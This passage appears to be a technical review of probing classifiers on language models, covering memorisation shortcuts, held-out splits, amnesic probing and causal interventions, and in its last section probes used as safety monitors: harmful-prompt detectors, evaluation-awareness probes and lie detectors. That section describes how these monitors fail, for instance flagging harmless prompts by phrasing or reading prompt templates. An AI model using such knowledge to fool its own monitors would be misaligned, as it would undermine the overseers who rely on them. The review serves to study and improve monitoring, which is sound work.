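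Improbable text doesn't seem to be a problem in itself. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found that a word's predictability in context hardly affected the accuracy of syntax probes on ordinary English text. But even the least predictable words in ordinary text are mostly real words that appeared in the encoder's training data, so this result doesn't answer the objection to pseudowords.

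### Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

Carefully chosen natural sentences can also provide a demanding test. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, scored every example for hardness, trained probes only on examples below one cut-off, and tested them only on examples above a higher one. They reasoned that a probe that reads a general property from the vector should still work on hard examples after training on easy ones. They probed all layers of BERT for part of speech and the label of the grammatical relation between two words.

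A probe trained on easy examples could score low on hard ones simply because they are hard. The control condition therefore tests on the same hard examples after training on the full range, and only the difference between the two scores counts as a failure to generalise. The easy set is smaller than the full set, but randomly halving the full training data lowered the score by at most one point, so size explains little of the difference.

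Sentence length made little difference. Probes trained on sentences of fewer than 17 words and tested on sentences of more than 29 words usually scored within one or two points of the control on part-of-speech tagging. This is a mild test, because long sentences contain plenty of easy words.

Arc length, the number of positions between two linked words, was much more revealing. The test arcs spanned more than four positions.

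| Arcs in the training data | Best accuracy on long arcs in any layer |
|---|---|
| Adjacent words only | 46% |
| Words one or two positions apart | 62% |
| All lengths (control) | 85% |

The control shows that BERT's vectors contain enough information for a probe to label most long arcs. The probe trained on short arcs didn't learn to use it, so it must have learned something that works for nearby words but fails for distant ones. The context-only hypothesis would predict this, since BERT's vectors identify words three positions away only 14.7% of the time.

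Part of the gap may come from labels that were rare or absent in the training data. Some relations, such as the link between a main clause and a "because" clause, rarely join adjacent words, so a probe trained only on adjacent words would have seen few or no examples of them. The control doesn't correct for this. Kunz and Kuhlmann add that a failure to extrapolate doesn't show that the knowledge is missing from the vector, because many different features can fit the easy examples and the probe may have learned the wrong one. They consider the risk of underestimating what a vector contains acceptable because ordinary probing tends to overestimate it.

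### When recall gives the wrong answer

Another of their splits tests memorisation of the target word directly. For part-of-speech tagging, they trained the probe on easy examples, where the word has its most frequent tag, and tested it on hard ones, where it does not. If "walk" is usually a verb in the corpus, the probe sees it only as a verb in training and must recognise it as a noun in the test. A probe that relies on memorised tags would therefore get every test example wrong, whereas in a disjoint split it would have no memorised tags for the test words.

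Accuracy was 23 to 42 points lower than with ordinary training and test sets, depending on the layer. It was very low in the first layers and much higher in the later ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the probe relies heavily on the word form in the early layers and on more general information later. The control also scored 11 to 35 points below the ordinary setting. So even a probe that has seen the rarer tags in training is much less accurate on them, as we would expect if it favoured each word's usual tag.

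A word that never occurred in training also counts as hard under their formula, because it has no most frequent tag. The hard set probably mixes ambiguous words with unseen ones. This matters most for BERT's static layer, where a word has nearly the same vector in every sentence. A probe on that layer can rarely predict a word's unusual tag after training only on its usual one, so most of its correct answers must come from unseen words. Separate scores for the two groups would show how well probes on later layers predict a tag other than the memorised one.

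Kunz and Kuhlmann also tried defining hardness by how slowly or poorly other probes learned an example. These splits produced some of the largest drops, but they consider these splits less useful because it is hard to tell what the hard examples have in common.

### Distance and variety in newer studies

The weakness at a distance also appears with larger training sets and models other than BERT. Diego-Simón and colleagues also trained structural probes on Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, using arcs of all lengths. In invented sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe often linked "moves" to "cat". This happened more when both nouns agreed with the verb, which made the nearby noun look like a possible subject. They suggest that one likely cause is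 that most arcs in the training data join adjacent words. The probes still did far better than linking words by distance alone.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, asked why a probe recovers some grammatical relations so much better than others. They measured accuracy separately for 42 relations and fitted a regression with three predictors: the average distance between the linked words, the spread of those distances, and how varied the heads are. The head is the word that the other depends on. Their measure of variety is an entropy that treats similar words as partly the same:

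H = −Σₓ p(x) · log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) · p(y)

Here p(x) is how often x is the head in the relation, and Z(x, y) is the similarity between the fastText vectors of x and y. If all heads are near-synonyms, the inner sum is close to 1 for every word, so H is close to zero.

The three predictors explained 74% of the variation in accuracy on BERT. Accuracy fell by about 8 points for each additional bit of variety, and it also fell with greater distance. The results were similar on four other models. Vigneaux and colleagues take these drops as a sign that abstraction is limited, because a fully abstract representation of "object of a verb" should work equally well for every verb.

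A probe that depended on particular words would produce the same pattern. A correlation across 42 relations isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations, and relations with varied head words may be harder for other reasons. Splitting the data so that no head word occurs in both the training and test sets would help, because a drop in performance mainly on relations with few distinct head words would suggest memorisation.

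Vigneaux and colleagues also repeated the analysis on a model trained on text with scrambled word order. The probe did worse on some relations, including some that probes normally recover best, and they suggest that it may detect these by recognising short, familiar word sequences. The drop shows that word order in training matters for these relations, but not whether an ordinary model uses that order to store word sequences or to learn grammar.

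### New topics bring fewer new words than one might expect

A researcher can also change the subject matter between training and test. Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, used 25,492 arguments about eight topics, including gun control and nuclear energy. They compared probes tested on their training topics with probes tested on new topics, keeping the sets the same size. The probes covered three linguistic tasks and stance, meaning whether an argument is for, against or neutral. Scores are F1 averaged over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The changes between topics are averaged over eight encoders, and the figures for unseen items over five.

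| Task | Change on new topics | Unseen items, same topics | Unseen items, new topics | Score on unseen items relative to all, same topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | −1.2 | 15% | 22% | −1.9 |
| Parts of speech | −0.5 | 14% | 19% | −15.8 |
| Named entities | −4.5 | 35% | 49% | −6.0 |
| Stance | −11.0 | – | – | – |

Part-of-speech probes lost only 0.5 points when tested on new topics, although they scored almost 16 points lower on words they had not seen in training. Common words recur whatever the topic, so the share of unseen words rose by only five points. The expected loss is roughly 0.05 × 16, or 0.8 points, which is close to the observed loss. A small loss on new topics is therefore poor evidence that a probe hasn't memorised words, and a topic split can't replace a disjoint target split.

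The 16-point deficit doesn't measure memorising alone, either. The unseen words are also rarer and include almost no pronouns or determiners. Because the average weights all classes equally, a few errors in those small classes can lower it.

For named entities, the same estimate is about 0.14 × 7, or one point, but the observed loss was 4.5 points. Most of that loss must have another cause, perhaps that different topics involve different kinds of entity. On a second data set, of tweets about five financial topics, Waldis and colleagues found a loss of only 0.9 points for named entities, but still 9.5 for stance.

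They also removed from the vectors whatever a linear classifier could use to tell how specific a word is to one topic. Scores for some encoders then fell sharply, by up to 34.6 points for parts of speech with GloVe's static vectors. But their middle category includes many function words such as "as", "on" and "these", so this probably removed information about parts of speech as well as topics.

Larger models scored higher on familiar topics without improving equally on new ones. The stance probe on Pythia 12B fell from 65.2 on familiar topics to 41.6 on new ones, where random guessing among three labels would score about 33. Its score on familiar topics therefore greatly overstated how well it would recognise stance on others. The drop alone doesn't show whether the probe had learned topical words or whether people express agreement differently in each debate. Some of the drop is due to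 the encoder, because the same probe fell only from 66.1 to 50.4 on a version of Pythia trained on text without duplicate documents.

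## Whether a well-split probe shows that the model uses the property

If a probe for tense works on new verbs, on long and short sentences, and on sentences whose other verbs have a different tense, then a classifier can recover tense from the vector. The model uses tense only if its output depends on that information, and a probe's accuracy can't show whether it does. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may not use a property that a probe can recover.

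### Models that have no use for tense

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on data in which tense was useless for the task, then checked whether a probe could still detect it. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers kept only 69,652 of the 392,702 sentence pairs in MultiNLI, the usual training set for this task, choosing those in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in this control data set, so it couldn't help a model choose an answer. They built similar sets with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and only singular objects (43,178 pairs).

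Training on less data could itself change a model, so the researchers trained comparison models on samples of the full data cut to the same sizes. One encoder summed word vectors, and three were recurrent networks that used the last state, the average or the maximum as the sentence vector. All four started from pretrained GloVe word vectors. The researchers then froze the encoders and trained a probe with 200 hidden units on the tense and number tasks from the 2018 suite, using disjoint target words. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent, where chance is 50%.

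| Encoder | Tense: comparison | Tense: control | Subject number: comparison | Subject number: control | Object number: comparison | Object number: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| Recurrent, average | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Recurrent, maximum | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| Recurrent, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

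On average, the probe lost only 0.8 points when the property had been useless in training. It couldn't have reached these scores by recalling labels for the target words, because the test targets were new.

The control models had also learned to do inference. On test pairs with the property held constant, they were right 58 to 67% of the time and beat the comparison models in 11 of 12 cases.

The control data were probably not perfectly uniform, since the automatic labelling agreed with the suite's own labels on only 88 to 89% of sentences. But a few exceptions are unlikely to explain scores this close to the comparison models'. The experiment shows that a probe can reach 80% even when representing tense wouldn't have helped the model in training. Its more important limit is that nobody checked whether the comparison models used tense, so it doesn't show how a probe would score on a model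 that relies on tense.

### Where the readable tense came from

Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on the full data but started from random word vectors, probing accuracy on tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%. A high probing score on an inference model may therefore reflect how its word vectors were trained more than the inference task.

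Ravichander and colleagues then repeated the control experiment with random starting vectors. Accuracy was 61 to 64% on tense, 67 to 71% on subject number and 62 to 65% on object number, and the control and comparison models differed by at most two points. They conclude that models encode these properties even when the task doesn't require them.

A simpler possible explanation for these lower scores is that a probe memorised labels for words other than the target. It could have done so because random starting vectors still distinguish words from one another. In the 2018 suite, the baseline that only counted words did about as well or better by using such words.

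An experiment with artificial strings avoids the problem. The premise and hypothesis were strings of the letters "a" and "b", and the hypothesis counted as following from the premise if both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" after the first letter of some strings and trained a probe to detect it. They tried four rules for inserting it:

- in a random half of the strings
- in premises that began with "a"
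- in premises and hypotheses that began with "a"
- in both strings whenever the hypothesis followed from the premise

The probe detected the "c" well above chance in all four cases, including the first, where the letter was pure noise. Smaller encoders did the main task equally well, but the "c" was harder to detect in them, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information it doesn't need.

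### Removing the property from the vector

To find out whether a model uses a property, a researcher can intervene, which means changing the vector partway through the computation and observing the effect on the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by deleting whatever a linear probe could find. If θ is the direction the probe uses and h is the vector, they replaced h with

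h′ = h − (θ·h / ‖θ‖²) θ

which has no component along θ. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so they trained one, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label.

"Amnesic Probing" removed six properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Removing many directions could lower accuracy regardless of what they encode, so the paper also tested removing the same number of random directions. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

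| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
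| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe detected phrase boundaries quite well, but removing them did not reduce the model's accuracy at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the effect of removing it, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The result also applies only to the last layer. When they hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers, the model's accuracy fell.

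In the experiments in the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it mostly had to reproduce its input. When the word was hidden, BERT predicted it correctly 57.0% of the time. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered this accuracy to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6%. For grammatical relations, accuracy fell to 4.7% with both kinds of removal, so that test provides no evidence that BERT uses them.

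### Narrower removal and smaller effects

Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the vector. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the removals with the word visible. For grammatical relations and the 45 tags, removing random directions now did more damage than removing the probe's directions, so these runs did not support the original conclusion.

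They then tried two methods that remove only one direction per class. Mean projection removes the difference between a class's average vector and the average of all the others. LEACE, a more elaborate method, provably removes everything a linear probe could use. Both had a clear effect while random removal had almost none, but the effect was much smaller than in the original study. With the 12 parts of speech removed, BERT predicted 86.9% of words correctly after mean projection and 90.2% after LEACE, a loss of 4 to 7 points instead of 32.

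*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* has a formula that helps explain why the original method needs so many directions. For two classes, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives one standard linear probe as

w = Σ⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages and Σ describes how the vectors vary within each class. Suppose that the first number in a vector is tense plus noise and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so it gives weight to a number that contains no tense at all. Removing w then leaves part of Δμ behind for the next probe to find, whereas mean projection removes Δμ directly.

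### Readable in every layer, used in some

The effect of an intervention is easier to interpret when the task depends on the property. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, hid the verb in sentences from Wikipedia and checked whether BERT preferred the form that agreed with the subject, such as "goes" over "go" after "the boy". They used the repeated-probe method to remove grammatical number from the vector for the subject noun or the one at the hidden verb's position. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

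| Layer | Number removed at the noun | Number removed at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any context) | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

They removed at most 70 directions per layer. Removing the same number of random directions lowered the score by up to 6 points at layer 0 and by no more than 1 point at any other layer.

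A linear probe could predict the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, but removing this information from layer 9 onwards had no effect. By then it had reached the verb's position, mostly through other words, and BERT no longer needed it at the noun. Preventing the verb's position from attending to the noun lowered performance by about 10 points, while preventing every position from doing so lowered it by up to 40.

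Lasri and colleagues also trained one probe on nouns and verbs together. It predicted number almost perfectly for both, but removing its directions harmed agreement at the noun and had little effect at the masked verb. Removing the directions that worked best for nouns had no effect at the verb's position, and vice versa. BERT therefore uses separate encodings of number for nouns and verbs, which the combined probe's accuracy does not reveal.

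Other recent studies have found information that probes can read but that has little effect on the model's behaviour. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), removing probe directions from a model that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes had about as little effect as removing random ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to separate features that mattered for both the probe and the model's output from features that mattered only for the probe. Removing the shared features changed the output far more often than removing an equal number of probe-only features.

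### The intervention inherits the probe's shortcut

If a probe relies partly on particular words, removing its direction also removes information about those words. A loss of accuracy may then come from losing that information instead of information about the property.

A vector with only two numbers is enough to show how this happens. Let t be 1 for past tense and −1 for present, and let w be 1 for one group of verbs and −1 for another. Suppose that the two always match in training, so the examples are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A probe that uses only t is always right, and each example lies at distance 1 from its boundary. A probe that uses t and w equally is also always right, but the distance is 1.41. Methods that look for the widest margin therefore choose the second probe. Removing its direction changes (t, w) into

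((t − w)/2, (w − t)/2)

The training example (1, 1) becomes (0, 0), so a model that used only w loses that information, even though it never used tense. The conflicting example (1, −1) doesn't change, so its tense is still there.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a widest-margin probe gives some weight to a correlated feature if that feature also separates the classes among the examples closest to the boundary. This holds even when the property alone would allow perfect accuracy, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the probe's direction reflects only the property.

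They also tested the problem on real data. They trained a classifier to detect contradictions in MultiNLI, where words such as "nobody" and "never" often occur in contradictory pairs. Its training examples either all contained such words or all lacked them, so it had no reason to rely on them. They then used the repeated-probe method to remove from the classifier's representations any information about whether negation words were present. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal, but not when they were uncorrelated. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude from the drop in accuracy that the classifier used negation. Comparing with random directions probably wouldn't reveal the mistake, because random directions rarely line up with the correlated feature.

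Elazar and colleagues have evidence that word identity affects their own results. They trained probes on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which a probe can solve only by memorising, and removed the directions the probes used from BERT. This harmed word prediction more than removing random directions, though less than removing part of speech. They reject the control task as a check on their method because a language model needs word identity to predict words. That is a fair objection to using it as a pass-or-fail test, but lost word identity could still account for some of the damage they attribute to part of speech.

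### Interventions tested on new words

An intervention that removes a direction needs its own split, in which the researcher learns the direction from one set of words and measures the model's behaviour on another. Even when the probe's training and test data share no words, the direction can still contain information about the training words.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tried this with people's names. They had Pythia language models complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a drink to", where the answer is "Anna". They wanted to know if a model keeps track of whether the giver was named first or second. They trained an invertible function to re-express the model's vector, swapped half of the resulting numbers between two sentences, and converted the vector back. If that half stores the order of the names, the model's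 answer should change to fit the order in the other sentence.

The training and test data shared names but no sentences. With a flexible non-linear function, the swap worked perfectly even on untrained models, which can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted function can make any network appear to follow any algorithm.

They then repeated the test on Pythia 410M with different names in the two sets. The method no longer worked on the untrained model, even with a complex function. On the trained model, the non-linear function still worked perfectly and a linear one did reasonably well. The perfect score on the untrained model had therefore depended on repeated names. They tested only one task and one model size, so it's unclear how often interventions have this problem.

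An intervention can also do without a trained probe or function. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, compared sentences such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", then copied the activity of selected neurons from one to the other. They measured the effect as

sufficiency = (G_base − G_swapped) / (G_base − G_source)

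G is the average log ratio of the probabilities of the two verb forms, "is" and "are". Its three values come from the original sentence, the same sentence after the swap, and the sentence that supplied the neurons' activity. A score of 1 means that swapping the neurons' activity has the same effect as changing the noun. Because "key" and "keys" are forms of one word, the swap changes grammatical number but leaves the rest of the word's meaning nearly unchanged, as a matched distractor would.

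Eighteen neurons and one attention head (a component that moves information between positions) carried most of the agreement signal in Pythia 1B. Yao and colleagues chose these parts using 400 pairs of simple template sentences, but the parts also worked on other sentence structures and on natural text from Wikipedia. They are therefore unlikely to be specific to the nouns in the templates.

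## Probes on large language models: the same shortcuts in detectors of harm and deception

Researchers also train probes on large language models to detect harmful prompts, lies and other properties that matter for safety. These properties belong to a whole text rather than a single target word, so researchers can't simply hold out target words. A probe can still memorise a topic, an alarming word, a prompt template or the style of a data set.

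Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested whether a probe can tell from a model's vectors that the model has memorised a passage, such as the opening of a well-known software licence. A probe trained to distinguish one memorised passage from one control passage was 100% accurate on every model they tested, because it had learned the passages' tokens. They therefore trained probes on several memorised passages, each with a paraphrase in the same style as its control, and tested them on a passage left out of training. To measure how well a probe could separate such texts by differences unrelated to memorisation, they repeated the test with two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised. Accuracy still reached about 80% in the middle layers of Mistral 7B, so 80% is a fairer baseline there than 50%.

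### Harmful prompts and alarming words

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined probes that label prompts as harmful or harmless. Each probe was a support vector machine trained on the model's last-layer vector for a prompt's last token. The training data combined one public set of harmful prompts with one set of harmless ones. On new prompts from the same two sets, the probes were more than 98% accurate.

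They then tested the probes on other data sets. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the probes labelled correctly when the harmless training data came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

| Model | Harmful training data | Same data sets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
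| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

In the last row, the probe flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the harmful HarmBench prompts, so it ranked some harmless prompts above every harmful one. A badly placed cut-off therefore can't fully explain the low accuracy. It could still have contributed, because each new test set contains only one kind of prompt, and on such a set a bad cut-off can ruin the accuracy of even a probe that ranks prompts well. The phrasing of the training data may also be partly responsible. Alpaca consists largely of instructions and the two harmful sets largely of questions, so a probe could have learned to tell questions from instructions.

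A naive Bayes classifier that used only words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100% on the same data sets, mostly above 95%. Surface cues can therefore produce scores as high as the probes' on familiar data, but this does not show that the probes used them.

To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8 to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts without changing their meaning, and the probes labelled 83 to 100% of the reworded versions correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned how harmful requests are typically phrased.

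The probes may also have memorised particular prompts. Wang and colleagues describe training them on the same harmful data sets from which GPT-4o made the cleaned versions, so many cleaned prompts may differ by only a word or two from a training prompt labelled "harmful". A probe that had memorised the rest of the sentence would flag them. Conneau and colleagues avoided this problem by never using both versions of a sentence. Rewording also removes the resemblance to training prompts, so the recovery in accuracy fits either explanation. Cleaning only prompts that the probe hadn't seen in training would help to distinguish between the two.

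The evidence on single words doesn't have this weakness. It comes from XSTest, a separate collection that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40 to 80% of these prompts as harmful.

Changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference. But when Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5 to 100% of prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models can therefore make a distinction that the probes failed to learn. The vectors given to the probes may not contain that distinction in a usable form, though, because asking the question changes what the model computes.

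### Holding out whole data sets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained and tested probes on 18 public data sets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. Fomin compared a random split, which puts prompts from every data set into both training and test data, with testing on each data set in turn after training on the other 17.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance). On Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 with the random split to 0.912 with whole data sets held out. On three other models, it fell by between 0.080 and 0.165. Part of the drop may come from pooling the results of many separately trained probes, whose scores may not be on the same scale, but accuracy within individual data sets fell too.

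Data set identity is a powerful shortcut here because six of the data sets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A lookup table for those eleven needs only eleven entries, compared with thousands of verbs for a tense task. The data sets are also easy to recognise. A classifier identified a prompt's source 89.1% of the time from Llama's vectors and 96.6% from sparse autoencoder features.

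The problem can also affect data sets that contain both labels. On one set that is half malicious, accuracy fell from 94.5% on its own test split to 69.1% when the whole set was left out of training. On another mixed set, it fell by only 1.2 points.

Training on more sources seems to help. Wang and colleagues and Fomin all probed the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B and tested on AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues' probes, trained on one source of harmful prompts, detected 15 to 42% of AdvBench and 8 to 29% of HarmBench. Fomin's probe, trained on more sources, detected 90.8% and 42.8%. The classifiers and samples differ somewhat, but the improvement on AdvBench is too large to dismiss. It may be partly due to similarities between the training and test data sets. Fomin warns that holding out one data set understates the problem when others were built in the same way.

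Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its data sets. They changed held-out accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The largest loss came from removing the 16 directions that best identified the data set, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Some of the information that identifies a data set therefore seems to help detect malicious prompts too.

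Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. Fomin found 14 features that looked like shortcuts, but removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features could replace them. A new data set may also contain kinds of malicious prompt that were missing from the probe's training data.

### When the prompt template gives the answer

Some researchers use probes to test whether a language model distinguishes an evaluation from ordinary use. They usually train the probes on benchmark questions and real users' requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. Benchmark questions often follow a fixed template, such as four answers labelled A to D.

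To separate the two, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used prompts of each purpose in both formats. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote users' requests in benchmark format, and opening lines from a dialogue data set were used as evaluation prompts in conversational format. Devbunova matched the lengths of the ordinary benchmark questions and user requests, then trained one probe on those two groups and another on all four. The table shows the percentage of prompts in each group that the probes on Llama 3.1 8B labelled as evaluations.

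| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational evaluation items | Users' requests | Users' requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary groups | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The probe trained on the two ordinary groups had learned to detect the template. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote users' requests in a formal academic tone without the template, this probe labelled almost none of them as evaluations, so a formal tone alone was not enough to produce that label.

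The other probe's success is harder to interpret. Each of the four groups comes from a different source, and the random split put all four in both the training and test data. A probe could therefore learn to recognise a source, such as the dialogue data set or text rewritten by DeepSeek-V3, and give the label that goes with it. The fall from 94.5% to 7.2% shows that crossing the two factors stops the probe from relying on format alone. Showing that the probe had learned what an evaluation is would require test prompts of each kind from sources absent from the training data.

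*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) adapts Hewitt and Liang's control task by constructing a direction that contains no information about evaluation and measuring how well it separates the test prompts. This direction recovers much of each published score, because the surface form of the prompts largely predicts their labels.

### Queries with misleading cues

A test set can also contain cues that point to the wrong answer. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used one to test probes for the capabilities that a user's query requires. Their probes answer three yes-or-no questions:

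- Source: does the answer need information from outside the query and the model's own knowledge?
- Transformation: does the information need processing, such as a calculation or comparison?
- World effect: does the query ask for a change in some external system, such as a booking?

Choo and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if all three answers are right, so chance is 12.5%. Half of the 1,600 training queries come from families of eight that share a scenario and cover all eight combinations of answers, so the topic of such a query is little help in predicting its label. Each family stays within one data split, and five of the 25 subject areas appear only in the test data.

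For the misleading set, GPT-5 wrote queries whose wording suggests a wrong answer to one of the three questions. In one query, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the question is how many it lists. The title suggests a need to check live inventory, but the answer is already in the query. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the candidates without seeing the intended labels and checked that each was clear and contained a misleading cue. Choo and colleagues kept 220 that passed and finalized the set before testing any probe.

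The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and three classifiers that don't use its vectors. The last three columns show accuracy on the question that each misleading query targets, where chance is 50%.

| Classifier | Ordinary test: all three | Misleading: all three | Source | Transformation | World effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 60.5 | 72.7 | 67.1 | 97.3 |
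| Word counts | 83.3 | 38.6 | 61.0 | 44.3 | 79.5 |
| Word and letter sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 | 64.9 | 44.3 | 76.7 |
| Sentence embedding (E5) | 84.1 | 37.3 | 55.8 | 55.7 | 75.3 |

If the probe had learned only what word counts can capture, its score should have fallen to about the same level as theirs. Instead it stayed 22 points higher, and probes on three other models scored between 58% and 62%. This is good evidence that probes on language models can learn more than surface cues.

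The probe's error rate rose from 6% on ordinary queries to 40% on misleading ones, so its ordinary score overstated how well it had learned the three distinctions. Some of the increase could be because the misleading queries are harder for other reasons. Kunz and Kuhlmann's control would help check this by training another probe with some misleading queries included, then testing both probes on the rest.

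The results also differ across the three questions. On transformation, the probe was right on 47 of 70 queries, and with so few queries its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 78%. It did best on world effect, but that label is defined in terms of the explicit verbs in the query. "Find a hotel" doesn't count as asking for a change, even if the user will probably book one. A probe can therefore do well on this question by recognising the right verb, which is much less abstract than judging what a query requires.

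The results don't directly contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who studied a different property and trained on data in which each source had a single label, so the source predicted the label. Choo and colleagues' scenario families removed much of that cue before training.

### What lie detectors learn from their training data

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes and found that training data also had a large effect. All eight are linear and differ mainly in the examples used to train them.

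The test consisted of 8,916 answers that three language models gave to factual questions. The models answered each question once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the models answered correctly as assistants and incorrectly in character. They counted the false answers as lies because these answers contradict what the model says by default.

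In this form of the test, a probe can score perfectly by detecting whether the instructions at the start of the conversation describe a character, because this always matches the label. The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers after the same character instructions, so that only the answers differed.

They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with another property. In the likelihood test, earlier examples make a false answer more probable than a true one. In the belief test, the instructions describe a character who privately believes something false. In the compliance test, a question such as 7 + 6 comes with a request to answer in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

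The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for probes trained on five kinds of data used in earlier work and for a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the answers in the wrong order.

| Training data | Different instructions | Same instructions | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
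| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after similar orders | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

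The probes in the first two rows were trained on true and false answers that followed the same instructions, and their scores barely dropped when the test answers also shared the same instructions. In the next two rows, the training instructions revealed the label, and the probes fell below chance. This supports von Klinski and colleagues' explanation that the failures come from the composition of the training data. One exception is another probe trained with orders to be truthful or untruthful, which fell only from 0.921 to 0.824.

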